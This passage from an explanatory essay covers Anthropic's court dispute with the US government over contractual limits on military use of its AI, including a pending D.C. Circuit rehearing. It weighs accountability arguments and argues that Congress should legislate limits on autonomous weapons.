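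On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both sides have a point about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can vote out Anthropic's board. If every supplier could decide which wars its products can be used in, companies that answer mainly to investors would be making military policy. But the Pentagon's position relies on other institutions to restrain it. A limit in a contract applies before anyone uses the system, while those institutions mostly learn of a mistake after people have died, and learn less when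 the details are classified.

"Any lawful purpose" also restrains the military only as far as the law does. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, and the US has opposed a binding one. Congress could settle the question better than either the military or its supplier by writing the limits into law, since it answers to voters and its rules would apply to every supplier. Without such a law, the military can buy from a company that asks for no limits.
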